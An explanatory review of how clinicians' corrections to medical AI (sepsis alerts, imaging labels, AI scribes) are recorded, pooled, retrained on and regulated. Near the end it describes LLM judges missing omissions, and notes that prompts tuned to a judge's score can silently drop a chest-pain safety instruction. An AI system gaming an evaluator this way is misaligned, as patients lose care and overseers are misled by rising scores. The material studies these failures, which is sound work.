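# Clinicians' corrections to medical AI: what they fix, what models learn from them, and what rules apply

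## How clinicians correct an AI output, and where the correction can go

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses information about a particular patient while they decide what to do. Older systems follow rules that people wrote by hand, such as a warning whenever a doctor orders two drugs that interact. Newer ones use machine learning. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a model, called learned parameters, until the model's outputs for a large set of past cases match the recorded answers reasonably well. Hospitals then run the model on new patients, and it is wrong about some of them. Clinicians often notice these errors and make a correction, which means they reject, relabel or edit the output. Corrections stored for possible use in changing the system are called feedback.

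Many clinical models are locked, meaning that the same input gives the same output until someone releases a new version, no matter how many clinicians disagree with it. Retraining produces a new version by changing the model's learned parameters with new data. Clinicians' corrections look attractive as training data because they come from trained people, concern real patients and are a by-product of existing work. But a correction is one person's judgement, often a hurried one, and may not agree with the reference standard. That standard is the best available determination of the right answer, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of several independent experts.

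### What there is to correct

A risk model estimates a probability, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours, and usually triggers an alert when that probability crosses a threshold. The clinician can agree or disagree, or override the alert and pick a reason from a list. These responses give little information about how to correct the model. If it estimates a 20% risk of sepsis and the patient does not develop it, that does not show that the estimate was wrong, because four in five patients with that risk should not develop sepsis.

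Image models mostly produce labels ("pneumonia", "no fracture") or outlines, such as the boundary of a tumour that a radiotherapy team plans to treat. A radiologist corrects a label by replacing it and an outline by redrawing it. A redrawn outline holds much more information than a replaced label because it also records where the error was.

Language models draft visit notes and replies to patients' messages, and clinicians edit the drafts before signing or sending them. An edit may correct an error, such as a wrong dose, or just remove a phrase the clinician dislikes. A log of the text before and after editing does not distinguish between the two.

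The form of a correction can matter as much as the number of corrections. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for correcting models that label medical images. For each label, the prototype shows a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the model. If the heatmap is in the wrong place, the physician draws a polygon around the right one. Further training then penalises the model both for wrong labels and for the gap between heatmap and polygon, while an engineer monitors performance. In a test on chest X-rays, physicians annotated 100 images, chosen with a rare finding called pleural thickening in mind. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.613 to 0.675. Training on the same images without the polygons left it at 0.613. The model trained with polygons was still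 weak, and when it reported pleural thickening, it was right only 16% of the time. This was also a laboratory test on a public dataset.

### Stated and inferred feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement about an output that the clinician deliberately records, such as a replacement label, a redrawn boundary, or a comment in a feedback form like the one in the imaging platform PACS-AI. Inferred feedback is a guess at that judgement from the clinician's behaviour, as when the software's designers treat closing an alert or not ordering a suggested test as disagreement.

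Clinicians dismiss alerts for many reasons, so a dismissal doesn't always mean they disagree with the model. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten doctors and nurses in Chicago who used the sepsis alert from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. The clinicians dismissed the alert when it conflicted with their own assessment, when the team was already evaluating the patient for sepsis, when something more urgent was going on, and when they were not on the patient's primary team. Only the first reason is a disagreement. When the team was already evaluating the patient, the clinicians suspected sepsis too, but training that labeled every dismissal "not sepsis" would teach the model the opposite.

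The reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert often don't show whether the alert was wrong. Most of the evidence comes from conventional alerts, but the override buttons are much the same as those for AI outputs. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of its 1,243 firings. In 650 of those overrides, or 88%, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. None of these reasons implies that the alert was wrong. With medication alerts, according to the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, common override reasons include "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended", so a clinician can override an alert while following its advice. In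 two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts, and that 68% of the free-text entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert for hospital admissions that fired by accident when outpatient staff opened the record, so overriding it gave no information about the patient.

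When clinicians don't respond to an alert, the reason is also hard to interpret. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failures. Agreement can reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own judgement or the evidence.

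Better design can remove some of the ambiguity. TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins, lets clinicians confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until they know more, so that uncertainty is not recorded as a "no". Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that clinicians at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the ones they evaluated. They also describe the system's risk method as learning from provider behaviour over time, so behaviour was already an input to the predictions. In April 2026 the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health, the company behind the commercial version of TREWS. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports the company's claim that this is the first cleared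 AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. Under the clearance letter, the device may not be the sole determining factor in assessing a patient, so the cleared use leaves clinicians free to disagree with it.

### One rejected alert, five destinations

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model used in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Every hour, a neural network uses each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other data to calculate the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the score is above a threshold, a nurse who opens the chart sees an alert with the main factors behind the score. The nurse can respond that no infection is suspected, that treatment or workup is in progress, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.

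If the nurse chooses "no infection suspected", there's a good chance that this is correct. The team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and in earlier work at that setting only 20.1% of positive predictions were true. At that rate, about four in five alerts would concern a patient without sepsis, so a correct rejection may not be evidence of a fault in the model.

**A correction may go no further than the chart.** The software then carries on as before, so there is no change to undo. This was roughly the situation with the rule-based sepsis alert that TREWS replaced. One physician told Henry and colleagues that the alert was "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after a provider had indicated that the patient did not have sepsis.

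A correction can also affect later outputs in the same case. In COMPOSER, answering "no infection suspected" silences the alert for that patient for eight hours, and either of the other answers silences it for twelve. The model and its threshold don't change, and the silence ends automatically. With a drafting tool, the clinician can do the equivalent by adding an instruction to the prompt, the text that the language model receives along with the request. The clinician can delete the instruction, and it need not apply beyond that note.

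A correction that is easy to undo can still do harm. Boussina and colleagues estimated that a typical 80-year-old man with sepsis received antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse had answered "no infection suspected" and 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse had promised to notify a doctor. Some of that gap surely reflects patients whose sepsis was harder to see, but if the nurse is wrong, the lost treatment time can't be recovered.

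A correction can change the settings for one clinician alone. COMPOSER has no personal settings, but if it did, a nurse's rejections could raise the threshold for alerts on that nurse's screen only. A drafting tool would usually store a doctor's earlier edits and insert a few of them into the prompt next time, which changes the output but not the learned parameters. Undoing the change means deleting the stored edits or resetting the threshold, which is simple if someone remembers that the setting exists.

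**The hospital's model.** The hospital could respond to rejections from the nurse and colleagues in several ways. The mildest is to change the threshold. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner, a health system that tested Epic's sepsis model on its own patients, sorted them into four risk categories and showed interruptive alerts only for the top two. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* treats thresholds as trade-offs that depend on the setting and its resources, so it makes sense to set them locally. A hospital can also recalibrate the model, adjusting the predicted risks to match the rates it observes, or change the rules around the model. After feedback from providers, the TREWS team made its alert wait for a sign of organ dysfunction. Staff can reverse any of these changes by restoring the old number or rule.

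Retraining on local data is a bigger step. Every two weeks, the team at UC San Diego checks COMPOSER's sensitivity and the share of its alerts that are right, and it would retrain the model if either fell below a set limit. This had not happened by the time of the study. The decision to retrain depends on measured performance, not on the nurses' answers. The study counted a patient as septic on the basis of a blood culture, at least four days of intravenous antibiotics and a worsening organ-failure score. That definition doesn't include the nurse's answer, though the answer may well influence whether anyone orders the culture. If a retrained model turns out worse, the hospital can return to the earlier version (a rollback), but only if it kept that version and noticed the decline.

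**The pooled model.** Owoyemi and colleagues report that Epic trained its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and that hundreds of US hospitals have adopted it. If a vendor in this position trained its next version on the rejections from every site, a nurse's click on "no infection suspected" would become one example among a great many. The new version would reach patients in hospitals with different staff, different habits and perhaps a different idea of what "no infection suspected" means. The vendor could withdraw a bad version, but each hospital would have to make the switch. Removing one mistaken click would be harder still, because training blends all the examples into the same parameters, and the dependable way to remove one is to retrain without it.

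### Attempts to close the loop

*Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) set out a detailed design for sending radiologists' corrections back to a model. It described three levels of maturity at Ohio State University, using a model that marks brain metastases on MRI scans. At the research level, the model's marks go to a separate archive and stay out of the patient's record. At the production level, they enter the hospital's main image archive, but radiologists cannot send corrections back. The feedback level adds a viewer, which opens from the archive with one click and lets the radiologist add, move or delete marks. The viewer saves the edited marks in a separate database. A training server periodically collects the new scans and marks, retrains the model and installs the update. Each result is labelled with the version of the model that produced it,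 which is necessary for tracing an error to a particular version later.

The team tested the idea by simulation, with 93, then 155, then 217 annotated scans. With the model set to find 90% of the metastases, false marks per patient fell from 14.2 to 9.78 and then to 9.12. Each step added 62 scans, but the first brought most of the reduction. The experiment shows that more expert-annotated scans help, which few would have doubted, but it does not compare edited AI marks with marks that radiologists draw from scratch. Edited marks might be worse if the model's suggestion sways the person editing them. Dikici and colleagues warned that a feedback architecture alone would not guarantee success.

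In *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, Das, Adams and colleagues (2026) searched two databases for studies, published from 2020 to mid-2025, in which human experts act on a medical AI system after deployment. Of 3,466 records, only 15 studies qualified. Five used the experts' feedback to retrain the model. In the other ten, clinicians could review or override an output, but the model stayed the same.

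Even 15 is a generous count, because several of the studies ran on public research collections, such as the UCI heart-disease data and sets of tuberculosis X-rays, rather than on patients awaiting a decision. The review describes one of the five retraining studies, on COVID-19, as involving clinicians during the model's development. It compares the studies on accuracy and similar measures of output, not on effects on patients. But the count also misses systems that hospitals do use, including COMPOSER and TREWS, probably because the search required phrases like "human in the loop" or "explainable AI". Das and colleagues conclude that the field lacks rigorous prospective evaluations in real clinical settings, and this evidence supports their conclusion.

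Some researchers favour an approach they call moderation, in which clinicians adjust a model's inputs, outputs or selected settings, such as a decision threshold, without changing its learned weights. This keeps the validated model intact, and the adjustments take effect at once. However, the model never learns from its errors, and moderation has also not yet been tested in practice.

Engineers therefore know, at least in outline, how to send the nurse's rejected alert to any of the five destinations. People disagree about which patients other than the current one a correction should affect, and who has to check it first. One view is that the correction should affect only the current patient. A second is that it should be pooled with others and the result returned to everyone in tested releases. A third is that it should be used to adapt the model at the hospital where it arose, and a fourth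 is that the tool should learn from the clinician who made it.

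## The case for letting a correction change only the current patient's care

The simplest answer is that the nurse's "no infection suspected" should affect only that patient's care. The model stays as it is, and improving it requires building and testing a new version. Most defenders of locked models would let corrections inform that new version, and object only to a model that changes between releases. The stricter position, that corrections should not inform later versions either, seems to have few advocates, though the result is the same wherever nobody collects the corrections.

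### Why keep the model fixed?

The main argument is that test results apply only to the version tested. When a hospital buys a fracture detector, it relies on studies of how many fractures a particular version misses and how often it raises a false alarm. If the model then learns from each week's corrections, those figures soon describe a version that is no longer in use. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about an algorithm that keeps learning, which "could diverge from the initial, FDA-reviewed version".

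Even a manufacturer's ordinary update can disrupt a working tool. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe and Australasia, mentions a commercial breast-screening model whose new version recalled a substantially different share of women for further tests. Its users had to recalibrate the decision threshold to keep accuracy acceptable. That problem followed a single update with a known date, and a model that changed every week could cause it repeatedly, with less warning.

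A locked model also gives the same output for two patients with the same findings. Suppose a sepsis model that isn't locked alerts for a patient on Monday, learns from a run of rejections on Wednesday, and stays silent on Thursday for a second patient with identical vital signs and blood results. If the second patient turns out to have sepsis, the hospital will struggle to explain why that patient got less warning. European device law requires "repeatability" of software, and Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* points out that a learning system cannot meet this requirement if repeatability means identical outputs under the same conditions. The argument is weaker for tools that draft notes, because many language models choose their words partly at random and can produce different drafts from the same input even if their parameters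 never change.

Errors are easier to investigate when the model stays fixed. Investigators can run a harmed patient's record through the same model and get the same output. If performance changes, they can also rule out a change to the model as the cause. Brady and colleagues imagine a hospital where a model that detects bleeding in the brain starts to do worse. The hospital's data show that the problem affects only one CT scanner and began after an upgrade to that scanner's software. If the model had been changing over the same months, the investigators would also have had to check whether those changes caused the problem. Good version records solve part of this problem, and the feedback system that Dikici and colleagues designed for radiologists included them. But a model that changed daily would need a stored copy for every day.

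A locked model also prevents one clinician's mistake from affecting other clinicians' patients. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) show that bad data can harm a model that does learn. AEGIS is a system for deciding whether a retrained medical model is fit for release. To test it, they repeatedly retrained a sepsis model and, in the last round, added 25,000 records with deliberately corrupted labels and measurements. The share of sepsis cases that the model caught fell from 82% to 43%, but its AUC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so a team watching only AUC could have missed the drop.

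The corrupted records made up more than half of the training data, so the experiment is a poor guide to what a few mistaken clicks would do. AEGIS also rejected the damaged model. The risk of one clinician's error spreading is therefore a strong argument against models that update themselves without a test, but a much weaker one against using corrections in a version that somebody checks before release.

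### Who insists on locked models

Some specialists who welcome learning from feedback still want the model fixed while clinicians rely on it. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, a report on remote heart monitoring in clinical trials, accepts that a device might learn from human feedback in a low-risk setting, but says that once the training is acceptable, "the model needs to be frozen until the next ...". *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* describes medical AI as a learning system but does not advocate real-time learning at the bedside. It notes that the definitive outcome often arrives late. A model that learned immediately would have to use less reliable signals, such as a click on an alert.

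The firmest opposition has come from Europe's notified bodies, the firms that certify medical devices for sale in the European Union. In October 2023 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the German notified bodies' alliance, IG-NB, considered AI that continues to learn in the field "in principle not certifiable". By November 2024 the position had softened a little. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a joint questionnaire for manufacturers, IG-NB and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, still did not regard devices that update themselves in the field as "certifiable", but they made an exception for manufacturers that keep the device operating safely within the limits of its documented validation.

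The notified bodies start from the rule that a manufacturer must validate software before selling it. Learning generally changes how a device performs, and a large enough change may require a new assessment. In their experience, manufacturers had struggled to prove that self-updating devices met the requirements.

A device that moved its alert threshold only within a range the manufacturer had already tested would arguably qualify for the exception, but one that relearned its parameters from whatever clinicians clicked probably would not. The questionnaire is not mandatory, notified bodies decide case by case, and a planned revision is to take account of the EU's AI Act. But the position was still current on 30 June 2026, when Team-NB (2026) listed the questionnaire's December 2024 version as active.

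Regulators in China and Japan take a similar approach. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, report that China's regulator does not allow adaptive learning during use and requires manufacturers to lock the algorithm so that the same input always gives the same result. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions.

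None of this is evidence that learning devices harm more patients. The notified bodies complain that manufacturers can't prove such devices safe, but the notified bodies also have their own interests to protect. Hogan Lovells attributes their strictness partly to court rulings that have increased their risk of liability. A notified body may be sued for certifying a bad device but is unlikely to be sued over an improvement that never reached patients. Manufacturers also have regulatory reasons to lock their models. *Who moved my scan?* describes how the makers of many healthcare AI systems remove their ability to learn at deployment to avoid a new FDA approval, "removing the risk along with the potency". *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that gaps in European rules may lead manufacturers to freeze their models too. The fact that nearly every product is locked is therefore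 weak evidence that locking is safer.

### Are approved tools still static?

Brady and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that "to date all AI tools which have received regulatory approval are static". This is still broadly true, though two later papers allow for exceptions. In October 2026 Afdideh and colleagues described marketed AI devices as "generally locked after authorization or certification", and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, published the same month, gives a similar account of most medical AI now in use.

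The larger change since 2024 is in how a locked device gets its next version. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, is still locked between releases. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the manufacturer updated the device under a plan the FDA had authorised in advance, so the update needed no new submission. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original.

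Overall, the FDA still evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, apparently none of which used generative AI. The record of authorised devices therefore contains almost no information about the language models that draft clinicians' notes.

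### Repeated errors and ageing models

Getting the same output for the same findings is less useful when the output is wrong. Suppose a model mistakes a skin fold on a chest X-ray for a collapsed lung, and a radiologist rejects the label. The unchanged model will make the same mistake on similar images at every hospital using that version, and radiologists will have to catch it each time.

Brady and colleagues are fairly confident that radiologists will catch a model's recurring errors. Almost all approved models assist radiologists rather than replace them, so the user typically notices a failure before the report is final. But their statement also cites a mammography experiment in which even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. If radiologists catch a recurring error nine times in ten, one in ten affected patients will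 still get a wrong report until the next release.

Locked models are also subject to drift. Hospitals replace scanners and change imaging protocols, software upgrades alter the noise in images, and the patients change. Brady and colleagues tell users to expect a locked model's performance to decline as a result. This weakens the argument from testing, because the hospital may now be using the tested version on patients and equipment unlike those in the tests. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* makes the same objection to device law in general, which assumes that a regulator can establish safety at a fixed moment and that performance will then stay stable.

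Some models keep performing well for a while without retraining. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on patients treated at their health system, Mass General Brigham, in the first five months of 2023. They then ran it silently and unchanged at the system's nine hospitals from March to August 2024. Their weekly measurements across 198,494 hospital visits detected no drift. Five and a half months is too short to show how the model would perform after three years, but the result suggests that a hospital can go some months without retraining a model like this one.

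### How long a repair takes

Defenders of locking have a good reply to both objections: users can report the problem, and the manufacturer can fix it in a new, tested version. This works only if the report reaches the manufacturer. Brady and colleagues ask, "at a very minimum", for a clear procedure and a named person who receives reports of unexpected errors. They also want the vendor to receive any AI result that a radiologist changes, to help improve the model. But in most of the image archives they describe, radiologists could not change the AI's results.

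Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in a device's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. A hospital can report that a device contributed to a patient's injury, but not that it misses slightly more cases than it did last year.

Epic's sepsis model shows how long the whole process can take. Epic released the first version in 2018. In June 2021, *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* (Dai and Pratte, 2021) reported on an independent test of it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model was learning to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers used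 a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. On close to 40,000 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The model also performed weakly outside Michigan. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later meta-analysis that found the model's average AUC was 0.65. Epic replied that the studies had mostly covered its first-generation models.

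Epic released the second version in November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan study appeared, and hospitals then had to adopt it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed four health systems that did. Oregon Health & Science University switched around the end of August 2023, MetroHealth in Cleveland that October and Emory in August 2024. The University of Michigan used the first version for its alerts until November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published the flaw.

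Many others took longer. According to figures Epic gave Dutta and colleagues, 125 organisations were using the first version in May 2025 and 78 were using the second. By August, 95 had the second and more than 100 still had the first.

The delay mattered because the new version was better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second did better at all four health systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Most alerts were still false alarms, but there were fewer of them for each case caught.

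A model that learned continuously would not necessarily have done better. A formal validation study exposed the flaw, not clinicians' rejections of individual alerts. Learning from clinicians' behaviour might even have made the flaw worse, since the original problem was that Epic had defined sepsis by what clinicians did. Locking the model also doesn't explain most of the delay. Many hospitals took longer to install the new version than Epic had taken to release it, perhaps partly because each had to train it on its own patients first. Epic could shorten that wait by helping hospitals switch, without having to let the model change between releases.

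## The case for pooling corrections and returning them in tested releases

Supporters of pooled updates accept waiting for a tested version, but they want clinicians' corrections to help build it. Clinicians everywhere would send their corrections to the developer, who would check them, build a new version, compare it with the old one and release it to all users. The model would stay locked between releases, which would keep most of the advantages of locking.

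The main reason to pool corrections is that a developer can find error patterns too rare for a single hospital to recognize. Suppose a chest X-ray model mistakes a pacemaker lead for a fracture once in every 20,000 images. A hospital that takes 20,000 images a year would see the error about once a year and might well dismiss it. A developer serving 200 such hospitals could receive about 200 examples a year, enough to spot the pattern and test a repair. The repair would also reach hospitals where nobody had noticed the problem.

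Much of the public detail about how this works comes from Abridge, a company that sells an AI scribe, which is software that records a visit and drafts the note. The company's white paper, *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* (Oberst, Liang and Lipton), lists problems that clinicians' comments revealed, including misspelling newly released drugs and confusing a parent with an infant patient. Neither problem is unique to one hospital, so it makes sense to fix them once for everybody.

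### From a correction to a release

The developer first has to collect each correction along with the model's version, the inputs the model received, who made the correction, and whether an earlier AI output had already shaped the patient's record. If engineers don't know the version, they may investigate an error they have already fixed. They also need the inputs to tell whether the model made a mistake or was missing information.

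The second problem is common. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 visits for which clinicians had edited an AI scribe's draft, and estimates that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a blood result that nobody mentioned aloud. The addition may be correct, but a model trained on it learns to write blood results it has never seen.

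Developers also need to sample carefully, because the clinicians who send feedback are a small and unusual group. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 visits at the University of California, San Francisco, documented with Abridge's scribe. Only 467 visits (0.93%) drew a written comment. Those comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians, and one physician wrote 151 of them. A cluster of complaints about sleep medicine seemed to come from a single specialist. A developer that retrained on everything it received would be tuning the scribe for a few people. It should limit the weight of any one user and also review a random sample of notes that nobody complained about.

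Independent experts then adjudicate the disputed cases, so that one clinician's mistake doesn't become a training label. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a perspective article led from Johns Hopkins University, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend that reviewers work without seeing one another's ratings and that the team keep the original ratings afterwards. They also distinguish disagreements about fact from disagreements about judgment. If reviewers disagree about whether a note contains the instruction to return if chest pain recurs, one of them is wrong. But good clinicians differ on whether a note is complete enough, and forcing a single answer would hide that difference.

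The developer waits until then to retrain the model or repair the system around it. The choice of corrections greatly affects the result. Jeong and colleagues trained three small language models to write hospital discharge summaries, using edits that another AI had simulated from clinicians' summaries. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to what clinicians write, but also added unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the team removed edits that the patient's earlier notes didn't support before training, most of the improvement remained and the accuracy problem largely went away. Hurried doctors' edits are messier than simulated ones, so filtering them might be harder.

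The new version must then do at least as well as the old one on sealed cases, meaning cases that weren't used to build it. This guards against a repair that fixes the reported error but causes others. Sealing matters because if a team tries twenty candidates on the same cases and keeps the best, part of that candidate's lead is chance and will shrink on new patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that a sealed set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases doesn't by itself solve this. Abridge's clinicians compare notes from the two versions side by side without knowing which is which. The white paper gives no figures for how often the new version loses these comparisons.

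Some problems appear only in use, so it makes sense to release in stages. According to Oberst and colleagues, Abridge starts with a few early adopters, whom it trains to edit carefully and comment fully. Choosing the first users at random is more informative. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, gave a tool called AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the tool ran in shadow mode, recording its alerts without showing them. By watching clinicians at work, the team discovered that slow computer systems were delaying the tool's advice, a problem they hadn't found in earlier testing.

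The last safeguard is rollback. Abou Mrad and colleagues want developers to decide before release what drop in clinical performance would trigger a rollback, because a team that has spent months on an update may otherwise find reasons to keep it. Abridge's *How We Evaluate Clinical Decision Support* promises the ability to "tune or roll back at any stage".

### A mammography model in Moscow

Moscow has tried something close to this process. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows Celsus Mammography, a commercial model that marks signs of breast cancer. Between March 2021 and December 2022, the model processed about 593,000 examinations from 112 medical facilities. Two of the paper's authors work for the model's developer.

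Radiologists could click to agree or disagree with each result. Thirty-three of them gave 8,406 responses and disagreed in 1,745 cases, or 20.8%. The testing centre passed these responses to the developer. It also sent monthly reports, for which an expert radiologist reviewed a random sample of examinations, 20 a month at first and later 80. After each major change, the centre measured the model's accuracy again on the same 100 mammograms, half of them abnormal.

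The AUCs of the five successive versions were 0.73, 0.81, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.91. From the first version to the last, the share of abnormal cases the model caught rose from 62% to 85%, and the share of normal cases it correctly cleared rose from 84% to 93%. In January 2023 Moscow's compulsory health insurance began paying for readings that used the model.

The model clearly improved, but it is hard to say how much the radiologists' clicks contributed. The rise from 0.73 to 0.81 came before the model entered routine use, so their responses can't explain it. Later updates also included more training data and changes to the network's design. Radiologists plainly did influence what the product reported. At their request, the developer added a category for fibrocystic changes, which are benign, and the standard scale for grading mammograms.

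The accuracy test was also far from independent of the model's development, because the developer revised the model between rounds on the same 100 cases. The test included only 50 abnormal mammograms, so the fall in sensitivity from 92% to 85% between the last two versions amounts to three or four patients. Scores in the monthly expert review dropped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the drop to a change of expert, but the fourth update also arrived in month 15 and might have caused it. Keeping the same reviewer through an update, or having both reviewers score some of the same cases, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The study didn't record cancers detected, women recalled or cancers missed at screening, so it can't show whether patients were better off.

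### An agent in the health record

Feedback can also lead to repairs that don't change the model's parameters. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, which listens to a visit and turns it into structured chart entries, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and plans. Its maker, Canvas Medical, sells electronic health record systems and employs several of the paper's authors. Between September and December 2025, clinicians using Hyperscribe sent 107 comments, some of which covered more than one theme.

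| Theme | Comments | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate chart entries, such as one-sentence plans | 42 | New method for detecting instructions in the conversation; better prompts; custom prompts for individual users |
| Praise | 26 | None |
| Trouble pausing or stopping a recording | 22 | Permanent play, pause and stop icons; a status indicator |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | Users can give examples of the structure they want |
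| Statements attributed to the wrong person | 8 | Prompt rewritten to separate patient, clinician and family; new speech-to-text provider |

Specific complaints can help engineers fix errors such as wrong attributions. One clinician reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the software recorded them as hers. Engineers traced such errors to vague instructions about speakers at one stage of the software and rewrote the instructions. After that and the change of speech-to-text provider, only two more complaints of this kind came in.

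Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while praise rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the process works, and it probably did work for the faults the engineers fixed. But the change in percentages doesn't show that care became safer. If clinicians send ten error reports and two compliments one month, then ten error reports and fifteen compliments in a later month, error reports fall from 83% to 40% of comments even though their number hasn't changed. The monthly numbers were also small, possibly as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, judging by the percentages.

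Clinicians may also stop reporting errors that they still correct, as Dai and colleagues point out, and unnoticed errors are never reported. The monthly percentages also don't reflect severity: a complaint about the pause button counts the same as a report of one patient's data contaminating another's. Shah and colleagues mention contamination of this kind, with the cause unclear, among the issues that Canvas referred for longer investigation.

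Canvas also tested each candidate version on 823 cases, using an AI to score the results against criteria written by clinicians. The median score stayed at about 84% through three rounds of changes to prompts and structure, then rose to about 95% when the company switched to newer underlying models. So the largest measured gain came from better models and had little to do with the feedback.

### Using AI judges to handle the volume

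Writing and checking the criteria for those cases took clinicians 919 hours. Each set of criteria cost about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and about two cents when an AI did. That difference explains the appeal of AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output against stated criteria. Abridge uses them to screen notes from live visits, after checking their grades against clinicians' annotations.

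A judge can also check notes for the problems that users complain about. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) used an AI to turn comments and ratings from about 22,000 visits into 25 yes-or-no questions for a judge to answer about each note. In 109 pairs of notes, the ones that experts preferred scored significantly higher on this checklist, but not on one that the AI wrote without the comments. The questions cover only what users complain about, though, and users are unlikely to complain about an omission they didn't notice.

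LLM judges are also bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often the flawed note got the lower score, where guessing would give 0.5. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when one was missing. A judge can check an invented examination against the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. This gap is serious because omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors in the three audits the paper cites.

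Rewording the judge's instructions didn't help much. Making the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of notes with a missing fact, at a false-alarm rate of about 6%. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues mention, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, which is a good reason to keep people reading a random sample of the notes that judges pass.

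The problem gets worse when the judge's scores help to shape the system. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a scribe that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and a judge whose criteria don't cover follow-up instructions. The team tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. A prompt that drops the instruction loses no points, so the team will keep it if it scores slightly better on tone. Over many rounds, the omission can become more common while the score keeps rising. This can happen without retraining, although retraining on the judge's verdicts has the same effect.

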